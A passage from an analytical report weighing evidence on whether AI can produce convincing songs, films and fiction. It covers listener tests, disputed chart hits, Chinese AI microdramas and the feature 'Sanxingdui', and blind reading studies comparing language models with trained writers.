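The real listeners did worse than chance. About 1,125 of 9,000 coin-tossers would have passed, but only 3% of the 9,000 listeners did, or about 270. The low score could come from a habit of guessing "human" rather than from hearing AI music as more human than human music. If listeners heard no difference but assumed that most music is made by people, they might call any given track AI only one time in five. They would then label all three tracks correctly 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), almost exactly what Deezer reported. The announcement doesn't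 give results for each track, which would show whether something like this happened.

At most, the survey shows how the public hears three rock tracks. Its sample of 9,000 people is large enough for that, but it doesn't make the tracks typical of other music. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the figure, because it promotes its own tool for detecting AI music and has applied for patents on the technology. The figure has spread widely without these details. The German broadcaster DW, for example, repeated it and concluded that AI-generated audio is "really convincing".

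### Listening tests with more detail

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more informative test from Brazil in June and July 2025, which they reported in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They paired AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with human songs by independent artists, taken from a collection that predates such services. For each pair, listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI, or that they could not tell.

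Each listener judged four pairs of songs. The researchers put two of the pairs together at random and chose the other two because the songs shared a genre and a program rated them as very similar. To check that people were paying attention, they added a fifth pair, made up of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line says that it is not human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and did not know any of the other songs, which gave them 1,232 answers.

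Only 57% of the answers named one song as the AI one, and the main results cover just those answers. With random pairs, listeners were right 53% of the time, too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. It is probably easier to hear what is odd about a machine's rock song next to another rock song than next to hip-hop, because the two songs differ in fewer other ways. Counting all answers, including "both", "neither" and "can't tell", which were always wrong, listeners were right 34% of the time.

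Someone who hears an AI song with nothing similar to compare it with may well not realize that AI made it, but many listeners notice something when given a close comparison. When they answered correctly, they tended to comment on the voice, the sound or the production. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services.

The finding about similar pairs is much weaker than simpler analyses made it look. When Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for differences between individual pairs and listeners, they found that chance alone would produce an effect that large about one time in ten. The study also used only five AI songs in the random set and ten in the similar set. Reddit users chose which AI songs to post, and some labelled theirs as having human-written lyrics, so the study tested AI songs with an unknown amount of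 human help.

Musical training doesn't help people much in identifying who or what wrote a melody when they hear only a short one. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 musically trained people. A composer wrote some of the melodies, a small program trained on sixteen of his vocal works generated others, and the rest were the program's melodies with his revisions. The listeners had to choose among these three origins. Their answers about the program's melodies and the revised ones were close to random, and they misidentified the composer's own melodies 54.7% of the time.

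That last figure sounds worse than it is, because someone guessing among three options is wrong two times in three. The listeners did have a slight ability to recognize the composer's own work. But a bare melody lacks the singer, instruments and production that helped Figueiredo's listeners, so this experiment can't show how well the same people would do with a finished song.

People also give reasons for their guesses that don't help them guess correctly. Sun (2026), a doctoral student in computer music, describes in *Can you tell AI music from human music* playing melodies to a bar audience in San Diego, who were wrong about as often as they were right. In a 2023 experiment with jazz and folk tunes, Sun had found that listeners confidently cited complexity or repetition, though neither reliably indicated who had written the tune. Sun also reports a Missouri study in which every excerpt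 was by a human composer, but listeners mistook the electronic pieces for AI more often than the classical ones because they expected machine music to be repetitive. People who say they can always tell may be recognising a style they associate with machines.

In the tests described so far, listeners judged who made the music. *Melody or Machine* (2025) instead had people compare songs in blind pairs and turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Several sets of AI songs rated higher than the human ones for perceived realism. However, Udio songs from the researchers' own collection scored about 1,093, while Udio songs from another collection scored 887, a gap at which the higher-rated song should win roughly three comparisons in four. Even for a single service, then, the rating depends heavily on which songs are collected. Figueiredo and colleagues also cite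 an earlier experiment by Grötschla and colleagues in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to songs by independent artists. But the researchers had curated the AI songs by hand, and independent artists are a lower bar than the most popular musicians.

### Songs on the charts

A chart position shows that people bought or played a song, but usually not why. Which chart it is also matters a great deal.

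Xania Monet is a virtual singer whose gospel and R&B singles reached Billboard charts in 2025. Her creator, the poet Telisha Jones, has said that she writes the lyrics and uses Suno for the music. If so, AI also generates the performance, and the songs are evidence of what it can do with substantial human help.

In mid-November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, was number one on a country chart. DW calls it an entirely AI creation, from the instruments and vocals to the artist's image, but that description leaves open who wrote the prompt or the lyrics and how many versions that person threw away. Hot Press' *Research finds 97% of listeners can't tell the difference* (2025) identifies the chart as Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales, which counts paid downloads. Calling the track "the number one country song" would be very misleading, because most people now stream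 their music and a few thousand purchases in a week can be enough to top a chart like that.

The Billboard Hot 100 combines streams, radio play and sales across all genres, so a song needs a much larger audience to reach it. "Rubberz", a synth-pop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, came out on 5 June 2026 and reached number 58. It did not reach the top 40, a threshold that some expert surveys have used in their forecasts. In August several outlets called it the first AI-generated song on the Hot 100. The evidence of how it was made came out in stages.

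Listeners were suspicious even before the release, and both Fenix Flexin and his producer, Purps on the Beat, denied using AI. POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) interviewed several musicians, who all believed Fenix Flexin had used it but disagreed about how much. Another producer, Medasin, then argued that a program called Treblo had generated the whole song. According to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), Medasin showed how easily Treblo could reproduce the vocal style and pointed out that the file name of one early snippet contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin answered with the song's stems, the separate tracks for voice and instruments that a producer normally has. Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into stems, and Fenix Flexin eventually deleted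 his video.

On 3 August Treblo released a tool for recognising its own output, and when Stereogum tried it on "Rubberz" the result was "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. Its co-founder Ryan Tremblay said that someone "appears to have used our model", and Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce* reports that he said Treblo likely generated the entire track. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* reports that the rapper later wrote that he had never denied using AI and had only said it had nothing to do with the recording process.

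Both the artist and the company now say that AI was involved, and the classifier's result supports this. It is less certain that the song was "fully AI-generated". Tremblay said "likely", and his company gains from the publicity. The classifier can suggest that the sound came from Treblo, but it can't show who wrote the words or how many attempts the song took. Fenix Flexin's account conflicts with the claim, but he has contradicted himself, having earlier said that he recorded the song the same way as all his music. The outlets that call it the first AI-generated song on the Hot 100 cite no statement from Billboard.

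His part in the song's success is clearer than his part in making it. He was already known as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and the label Empire released the song. Both make it easier to reach an audience, and the argument about whether he was lying may have helped too. The hit shows that a great many people were willing to play the song, but not that critics or musicians would rate it highly. Stereogum's writer thought it "genuinely terrible". Many people suspected from the start that it was machine-made, so it was popular but not convincing in the sense of passing for human work.

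A few hits are also weak evidence about the typical AI song. In November 2025, Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or some 18 million a year. They made up 34% of its daily deliveries but only about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams fraudulent. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* puts the number at 90,000 a day in July 2026, more than half of all new uploads. The share of listening had also grown but was still small, at 1 to 3% of plays in April 2026 according to Charter97's Russian-language article *Как песни искусственного интеллекта захватывают музыкальный рынок* (2026). With so many attempts, a success can owe a lot to selection, whether by the person who chose what to release or by the public.

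### The verdicts

The claim that no AI system would produce a convincing song, even with people's help, no longer holds. Listeners in *Echoes of Humanity* could not reliably pick out songs that users had made with Suno unless they could compare them with similar human songs. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that listeners can tell AI songs from human ones in a close comparison. The evidence in 2025 partly supported that, but the newest songs in that test date from February 2025.

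It is still unclear whether a system can make convincing songs without human help. Neither the chart successes nor the Reddit songs come with a record of what people did. Chang and Jing used a program's output without revising it, but only for melodies, and a composer had spent a long time adjusting the program to his ear. If writing the prompt is the only help allowed, a simple experiment would settle the question. Researchers would fix the prompts in advance, take the first song each one produced, and play them all to listeners.

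The claim that nobody would value such a song after learning its origin is overtaken too, since even one listener who did would refute it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated an AI song just as highly as one labelled human-made, though they were 15 to 25% less willing to endorse AI music. That lower willingness suggests that people don't value it as much in every respect. The claim that no machine's song will count as art is untestable as worded.

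Hofstadter's claims have held up better than the story of his defeat suggests. Nobody was selling a twenty-dollar box that composed like Chopin within fifteen years of 1979, so if "soon" meant ten or even fifteen years, his forecast was correct. His expectation of no new kinds of beauty "for a long time" has also held so far, but it is hard to say what would refute it, and the tests described here only compare machine music with kinds that people already know. Both claims rested on his belief that music with the expressiveness he heard in Chopin must come directly from someone who feels, which his evening at the piano in 1995 overturned.

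## Film: short clips, serial dramas and feature films

AI can be good enough to make short clips but not feature films, because a clip has to stay coherent for only a few seconds and a feature for an hour and a half or more. Several of the best-known sceptical remarks about film are about whether machines can understand the physical world or write a good script, not about how the pictures look.

### LeCun on generating pixels

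In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a program that turns a written description into video, and suggested that such programs could become simulators of the physical world. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X that modelling the world for action by generating pixels was wasteful and "doomed to failure". He was not dismissing AI video, though the phrase may suggest otherwise on its own. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist*, also quotes LeCun's follow-up post: "There is nothing wrong with that if your purpose is to actually generate videos."

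A month later LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, that "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities". He headed another slide "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images". That heading comes in a part of the lecture on how machines could learn a world model, an internal model that a system uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. Out of context, the two lines look like a denial that programs can make good pictures, which would have been plainly wrong even then, but LeCun shows off Emu, Meta's own image generator, on an earlier slide.

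His argument, which The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead* also summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. The world is only partly predictable, so many different things could happen next in any scene.
2. A text program can handle this by giving every possible next word a probability, because the number of words is finite. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.
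3. A program that generates video must also fill in every detail, including the details that don't matter.
4. Generating pixels is therefore a poor way to learn what a machine needs to know in order to recognise things or plan.

Uncertainty about what will happen next is much less of a problem for generating a clip than for planning. When another car approaches a junction, a robot driver has to allow for it turning either way, but can ignore how the leaves on the trees will move. A video generator only has to show one of the turns and make the leaves look natural.

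In his posts and slides, LeCun did not deny that AI could generate convincing video, and he came close to granting it in his follow-up post. The quality of generated clips therefore can't show whether he was right. To test his claim, researchers would have to find out whether systems trained to generate video can plan and act well.

### Affleck, Cameron and Besson on writing and originality

At a CNBC conference in November 2024, Ben Affleck said that AI could write excellent imitative verse but "cannot write you Shakespeare". He also thought that AI would for some time lack the taste needed to choose actors and shape what happens between them, and that films would be among the last things it replaced. His claim about film was closer to "not soon" than to "never", though he gave no date. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that chatbots write badly because they tend towards the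 average, the same argument that Dahlstedt makes about music. He thought AI was unlikely to make whole films from scratch, but expected it to be a useful tool.

In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a company Affleck had founded to make AI tools for post-production, the work on a film that follows the shooting. This is consistent with what he had said, because a director who uses AI to correct the lighting in a scene still needs somebody to write the scene and somebody to act in it. BGR's *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* mentions that people online mocked the use of AI in Affleck's Netflix film *Animals*, but that also has no bearing on whether AI can write. A script that a machine wrote with little help and that good judges placed among the best would count against him. His business does give him a reason to describe AI as a helper rather than a replacement,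 so his claims are worth checking, but having a motive doesn't make them false.

In July 2023 the director James Cameron told Canada's CTV News that he did not believe a program reworking what people had said about love, fear and death would move an audience. He suggested waiting twenty years and said that if an AI won the Oscar for best screenplay, "we've got to take them seriously". This test is easier to check than Affleck's remark because it names a prize and a rough date, 2043. A win would be strong evidence that AI can write, but the lack of one might only reflect the award's rules on who can enter.

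The French director Luc Besson went further at a film festival in December 2024. According to Xinhua's *AI rewrites the script for Chinese cinema*, he said that AI might draft a sequel to his film *Dogman* but could never create anything as original as *Dogman* itself or *The Big Blue*, because it relies on existing material. Besson was repeating the recombination argument, and he did not say who would judge originality.

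### Why longer films are harder

A formula on one of LeCun's Harvard slides, which he applied to text, also helps explain why length matters so much in film. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the probability that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Suppose a video program produces a visibly flawed shot one time in fifty. The chance that ninety shots will all be fine is then about 16%, and for a feature with 1,200 shots it is less than one in a billion.

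The formula holds only if flaws are independent and nobody fixes them. Film-makers do fix them, usually by regenerating the shot until it comes out right. This works well for a single clip, but less well when shots don't match each other, for example when a character's nose changes shape from one scene to the next. A new version of the second scene has to match every other scene with that character. Longer films therefore need more human work as well as better models, and it becomes harder to say how much of the result the machine made.

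### Clips: from melting noodles to rabbits

In the spring of 2023, people shared an AI clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, in which his face and the noodles kept melting into new shapes. Less than a year later, OpenAI presented Sora with clips that ran for up to a minute and were far more stable. By July 2025, an AI clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline, made to look like night footage from a home security camera, had drawn well over 100 million views on TikTok, and many people said they had believed it was real. The security-camera style helped, since viewers expect grainy footage from a cheap camera and the grain hides mistakes.

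The work needed for a short film also fell quickly. Xinhua's *AI-powered Chinese hero tale captivates global audience* (2026) describes a small team in Wuhan led by Yang Hanhan, who had no background in film. In early 2025, four of them needed more than a week to make a one-minute video about the city's noodles, and Yang admits the video was not great. A year later, three people made a four-minute war film about the ancient general Huo Qubing in 48 hours of work and spent about 3,000 yuan ($435) on computing. Some of the gain must have come from a year of practice rather than better models.

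The team generated about 1,700 images for the war film and chose 90 of them as storyboards, the pictures that plan out the shots. They turned these into roughly 500 clips, between five and six for each storyboard, and edited the best material together. This selection matters more for judging the whole film than for judging whether AI can make one convincing clip, because choosing a clip does not improve it. If one clip in six is good enough, the program makes a good clip about one time in six with no human help beyond the prompt.

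By early 2026, video companies were advertising control as well as picture quality. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou promoted its video model Kling 3.0 for following prompts more closely and letting users plan a sequence with storyboards. The article also shows a comparison of a rival model, Seedance 2.0, with its competitors, but the comparison comes from Seedance's maker, ByteDance.

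This evidence is weaker than a blind test. People who comment on a viral video are not a random sample of its viewers, and view counts don't show how many viewers were fooled. A proper test would mix real and generated clips of the same subjects at the same picture quality, and would include the first clip generated from each prompt as well as those selected afterward. Still, the rabbit video does show that a generated clip can fool many people who aren't looking for signs of AI, and most people watch short videos that way.

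### Serial dramas: most of the new titles in China

Microdramas are serials made mainly for phones, with episodes that often last one to three minutes. In China they have become by far the largest body of AI film. Official data cited in Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) show that 430,000 microdramas came out from January to August 2026, thirteen times as many as in all of 2025, and that more than 90% were made with AI. Zhang's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) gives a total of 490,000 by the end of September, also with more than 90% made with AI.

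The meaning of "made with AI" is less clear. Freedom Bunker's *China's First Fully AI-Generated Feature Film Flops At Box Office* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, describes the same 90% as dramas that "contained AI-generated material". A serial with human actors in front of generated scenery would fit that description, but few people would call it an AI drama. The figure is therefore good evidence that nearly all producers now use AI tools, but weaker evidence of how many serials have no actors or cameras.

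At a Beijing conference in November 2026, Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, said that only about 2,450 of the 490,000, or 0.5%, had become hits. Zhang's article does not give Huang's definition of a hit or the number of hits made with AI. AI dramas would account for more than 2,200 of the hits if they succeeded as often as others, but it is also possible that every hit was a live-action drama. The low hit rate does not show that the average serial got worse, because the number of titles grew fifteenfold and the audience did not, so the share that could become popular had to fall.

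Other figures show some AI serials do find an audience. El Diario de Sonora's *Sanxingdui* (2026) reports that AI-generated short dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, passed 200 billion views in September. One producer told Xinhua that an AI serial about vampires, aimed at North America, had more than 15 million views on TikTok. But watching an episode on a phone costs little or nothing, and a view might last only a few seconds.

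People in the industry also say that AI production still takes a lot of human work. Huang said that even with the best video models, Kunlun had never turned more than 20% of its batches of a hundred generated clips into a good drama. He blamed how the work was organised rather than the models. Cai Yiming, the chief technology officer of an animation company, said at the same conference that no model could yet plan a story and its visual language precisely. Both work for companies with an interest in AI production, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, though they may have reason to stress how much skill it takes.

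### How people made "Sanxingdui: Future Past"

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* opened in Chinese cinemas on 23 October 2026. It is a 100-minute science-fiction film about an archaeologist, ancient bronzes and a future in which people have handed control to algorithms. Its studio, Bona Film Group, presented it as China's first feature generated entirely by AI. Profil, a Russian magazine, notes that AI features had come out earlier in India and Malaysia, but only in a few cinemas, while this one had more than 10,000 screenings on its first day.

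Before the feature, Bona and Douyin released a serial in July 2024 that was set partly in the same ancient civilisation, according to China Media Project. Its makers generated twelve three-minute clips with human guidance and edited them with Douyin's own AI tool, Jimeng. Douyin soon reported more than 20 million views. The feature got its screening licence in April 2026. Caixin Global's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reports that regulators classed it as animation because they had no category for AI films.

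"Entirely by AI" describes the film's pictures much better than its production, which involved nearly a hundred people. The producers told the Global Times that the film cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) and took over two years. According to Global Times' *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, the team divided the work into seventeen professional functions, including directing, lighting and editing. They made over a hundred versions of the whole film and generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, or about 200 for each second of the finished film, compared with seven for Yang's war film.

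Accounts of who wrote the script conflict. Centrum.cz's *Čína natočila první celovečerní film pomocí AI* (2026) reports that people were responsible for it. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Guardian report, says the studio used its own AI tool, Bowen, to write it. These accounts could both be true if people revised what Bowen wrote. Crediting or blaming AI for the dialogue would require knowing who wrote which lines.

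The tools also improved while the team was using them. One of the producers, Qu Jixiaojiang, said they had substantially reworked the whole film at least five times. At first they were testing whether they could make certain scenes at all, and only later could they concentrate on making them convincing. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad, summarising an analysis from Sixth Tone, links this rework to new versions of the video models. A scene that was the best anyone could do in 2024 might look poor beside one from 2026. Pictures that looked fine on a phone also did not always look good on a cinema screen.

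### What viewers saw, and how few came

The film earned about 1.2 million yuan from some 41,000 viewers in its first four days. City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reports that on opening day the film had 2.8% of all screenings in China but filled only 1.1% of its seats, or roughly one viewer per screening. After three weeks it had earned 1.8 million yuan, according to Freedom Bunker. That is less than a fifth of the producers' stated budget, and cinemas and distributors keep part of the revenue. Freedom Bunker puts the cost at tens of millions of yuan, which would make the loss much larger.

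Some reviewers on Douban, a Chinese review site, praised the visuals and the music. Others complained that characters changed in appearance, that lips did not match the words and that the story was disjointed. Keeping a character's appearance consistent gets harder as a film gets longer. According to Enikos, the Guardian's reporter found some characters strikingly real and others unsettling, and noticed that all of them ran too smoothly, but thought the film was not necessarily much worse than many ordinary action films. ABC Color's *China lleva por primera vez a sus cines un largometraje* (2026) reports that one viewer wrote online that they "often forgot" AI had made the film.

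The story may be disjointed because of how the producers worked rather than because they used AI. The state newspaper People's Daily criticised them for reportedly generating sequences first and then building a plot around them. A film made this way with cameras and actors would probably be confusing too.

### Why the takings don't explain the failure

The empty cinemas have several possible explanations besides AI films being bad or audiences rejecting them. Liu Haibo, a professor at the Shanghai Film Academy, pointed out that the film had no stars and a title with little commercial appeal. Wang Xing, who does publicity for a group of cinemas in Chongqing, said that it came out in a quiet period and that people used to watching AI animation for free might not want to pay for it. Chinese cinemas also took almost 30% less in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier.

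Opening-day attendance is especially weak evidence about the film's quality, because hardly anyone had seen it yet. People stayed away because of what they expected from the trailer, the subject or the words "AI-generated", or because they had never heard of the film. The best sign that the film itself put people off would be a steep fall after good early attendance, but early attendance was poor.

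Box office figures don't show why people chose not to buy a ticket. El Diario de Sonora quotes Iris Yang, who saw a preview and said the quality was not worth the price of a ticket, but that she would probably pay if AI could match *Avatar*. She objected to this film and not to AI, but the figures can't distinguish her from someone who refuses to see any AI film.

Several commentators compared the film with *Niu Lai*, a crude animation that a mother and son spent five years making for less than 100,000 yuan. It earned more than 64 million yuan. Its success shows that Chinese audiences will pay for a film with poor visuals, so technical flaws alone can't explain why *Sanxingdui* failed. It may also show that they value human effort, since the story of the mother and son did much to attract them. But *Niu Lai* became a joke and then a news story on social media, which is rare for any film,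 whether or not it is made with AI. A fairer comparison would be with animations that had similar budgets, no stars and a release in the same quiet weeks. To isolate dislike of AI, researchers would have to measure how much the AI label changes viewers' opinions of *Sanxingdui* itself.

### Verdicts by length

The claim that AI could never make a convincing clip with people's help has been overtaken, because the rabbit clip refutes it. The claim that AI could never make one without help has very likely been overtaken too, if writing the prompt doesn't count as help. It is still undecided how often an attentive viewer can tell a good generated clip from a real one. LeCun made neither claim, and clips don't settle his own claim about world models.

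**Serials.** With human help, AI has produced serials that many people choose to watch, so the claim that it never would no longer holds. It is undecided whether the best of them match the best live-action serials. A Chinese regulator has called live-action drama the mainstay of quality, but as a statement of policy, not the result of a comparison. It is also undecided whether AI has made a good serial unaided, because nobody has published a record of what people and AI each did in the nearly half a million titles.

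**Features.** *Sanxingdui* would refute any claim that AI would never make the pictures for a feature with a wide cinema release. No film has yet refuted the claim that AI will never make a feature that most viewers accept as readily as an ordinary film. The closest evidence against it is the Guardian's lukewarm comparison with action films. The claim that AI will never make a feature unaided is even further from being refuted. KrASIA's *Inspired by viral hits, aspiring filmmakers are using AI* describes a film of nearly 50 minutes by seven people, who left the models running overnight and sorted through the clips each morning. Bona needed far more people, but this process is still far from making a whole film from one prompt, which is the subject of a forecasting market.

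Affleck's claim about Shakespeare and Cameron's about the Oscar have not been disproved either, and Cameron's runs until 2043. Besson's can't be tested unless someone names the judges.

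## Writing: blind readings and disputed prizes

A machine that writes has fewer things to get right than one that makes songs or films, because a poem or story has no singer's voice or actor's face where people might notice a flaw. Researchers have compared language models with trained writers in blind readings, with fairly clear results for short texts. Literary prizes are less reliable evidence, because when somebody accuses a winner of using AI, outsiders can rarely find out whether the accusation is true.

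### What writers said

Jefferson's condition in 1949 concerned what the machine felt, but more recent sceptics have doubted the quality of its writing. In 2024 Chiang called programs' fiction terrible, and Affleck said AI could not write Shakespeare. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes a similar judgement by the novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara, a Pulitzer Prize finalist. She described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and pointed out that great characters aren't polite and great plots aren't predictable.

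Vara's remark about ChatGPT could be true of the product as most people use it and still not apply to a model trained to write differently. In 2026 she wrote for The Atlantic about prize-winning stories that a detection program had flagged as AI-generated. If the program was right, AI prose had convinced literary judges who read fiction for a living, though Vara could still say it was not great.

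### Lay readers and poems

The best-known blind reading of poems is from 2024, a long time ago for this technology. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reports Porter and Machery's finding that ordinary readers often preferred a language model's work to that of canonical authors, even Shakespeare.

This result doesn't refute Affleck, because Shakespeare's English is four centuries old and people who seldom read poetry may well prefer a poem they understand the first time. But it does count against the idea that readers will notice when nobody felt anything while writing a poem.

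### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared language models with better writers than most earlier researchers had used, and asked two kinds of reader to judge the results. They recruited 28 people from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt, with no time limit. Each excerpt was to be up to 450 words in the style of one of fifty award-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions.

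Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The researchers recruited the other readers, 516 people with college degrees, through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The two groups made 10,920 judgements, about 87% of them by the Prolific readers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

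Each result is an odds ratio, which is the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose the human one. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human writing.

For writing quality, the trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt about 26.5% of the time. The ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of being chosen (0.265 ÷ 0.735 = 0.36) by the human excerpt's odds (0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77). Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for the human excerpts, but the trained readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The general readers' ratio was 1.82, so they chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time.

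Trained and general readers disagreed about which excerpts were better, although both groups read them blind. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well. As a group, the general readers slightly preferred the AI excerpts, but they hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### After training on an author's books

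The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a smaller set of selected texts. They bought the complete works of thirty of the authors, all living, and cut the texts into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers and models would have to imitate in the test.

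Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and readers compared it with three human excerpts in the style of the same author. This time, both groups of readers preferred the AI excerpts. In the table, the percentages for ordinary prompting are converted from the odds ratios, and those for the fine-tuned models are the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| Readers and question | Ordinary prompting: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Fine-tuned: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
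|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained readers did prefer the fine-tuned excerpts on quality, but only slightly. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 52% to 63%. Their preference on style was much stronger, as one would expect, because the models had trained on everything the author had published. The human writers worked from twenty passages and whatever they remembered of the author's books, so they may have been at a disadvantage.

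The human writers were also imitating other people, so the experiment does not show that readers would choose the machine over Atwood or Rushdie, or over the same 28 people writing in their own voices. It tests sentence writing much more than invention, because the instructions specified what should happen in each excerpt. Only thirty excerpts came from fine-tuned models, so a few unusually good or bad ones could shift the result, though the machine won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the thirty authors.

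Even so, the experiment refutes the common claim that AI prose is bad because language models have a polite, predictable voice by nature, since more training of the same kind removed that voice. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés explained part of the trained readers' dislike of the ordinary AI excerpts, and that this effect almost disappeared after fine-tuning. Marco and colleagues cite supporting research that measured originality by how much of a text could be pieced together from snippets on the web. In that research, training models to give answers people approve of lowered their originality score by about 30%. The blandness may come more from companies training chatbots to be agreeable to millions of users than from any limit of the method itself.

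Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. These readers chose to take the quiz, so they don't represent the public, but the figure is close to the 57% among general readers. Neither result covers texts that readers know were written by AI.

The three models in the experiment date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times, so the trained readers' dislike of ordinary AI prose may not hold for the models of late 2026. The preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is less likely to become outdated, because it shows that a model has already passed a claimed limit.

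### Why the studies disagree

Before this experiment, some researchers had reported that AI already wrote better than people, and others that it was still far worse. Marco and colleagues list six earlier comparisons. Average readers preferred the AI's writing in two of them, including Porter and Machery's. Literary experts preferred professional writers in two others, one of which compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. When literature students judged stories by other students and by language models, they rated them about equal overall. The models were at least as fluent, but the students were more creative and better at subtle humour.

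In most of these comparisons, more expert readers were paired with better human writers, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Porter and Machery's study is the exception, because ordinary readers preferred the machine's writing even to that of top writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment separates the two factors better, since both groups read the same pairs, and it suggests that readers' expertise matters a great deal.

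Marco and colleagues tried to find out what the readers were responding to. They combined five collections of judgements, covering 1,471 texts and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changes. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, based on how the texts' features differed. The features the program relied on most gave a rough profile of the reader's taste.

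The profiles fell into two groups. Readers in the first, mainly lay people, chose mostly on readability and richness of language, while those in the second, mainly experts, gave more weight to how a text develops its themes, varies its rhetoric and moves between emotions. A fluent story with an obvious theme could do well with the first group and badly with the second, so two careful studies of the same model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which readers they used.

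The explanation is plausible, but the evidence about expert readers is thin. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers, and another ten were literature students. They read different texts from the lay readers, so some of the difference in taste may come from the texts. Measurable features also leave out a lot of what critics care about, such as how a story uses other books.

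In 2025, the claim that ChatGPT could not write an excerpt that readers would prefer to a trained writer's was true for expert readers but not for general readers, at least with ordinary prompting.

### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction from across the Commonwealth. In 2026 it received 7,806 entries, which readers and judges cut to 200, then 25 and then five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026). Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old Trinidadian, won for the Caribbean with "The Serpent in the Grove", about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the judge Sharma Taylor calls Nazir's language "sublime" and praises its "restraint and quiet authority".

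The British magazine Granta published the five stories on 12 May, and some readers soon complained that Nazir's sounded like ChatGPT. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, ran the story through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. On 18 May he posted that a "100% AI generated story" seemed to have won the prize "in a Turing Test of sorts", as Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports.

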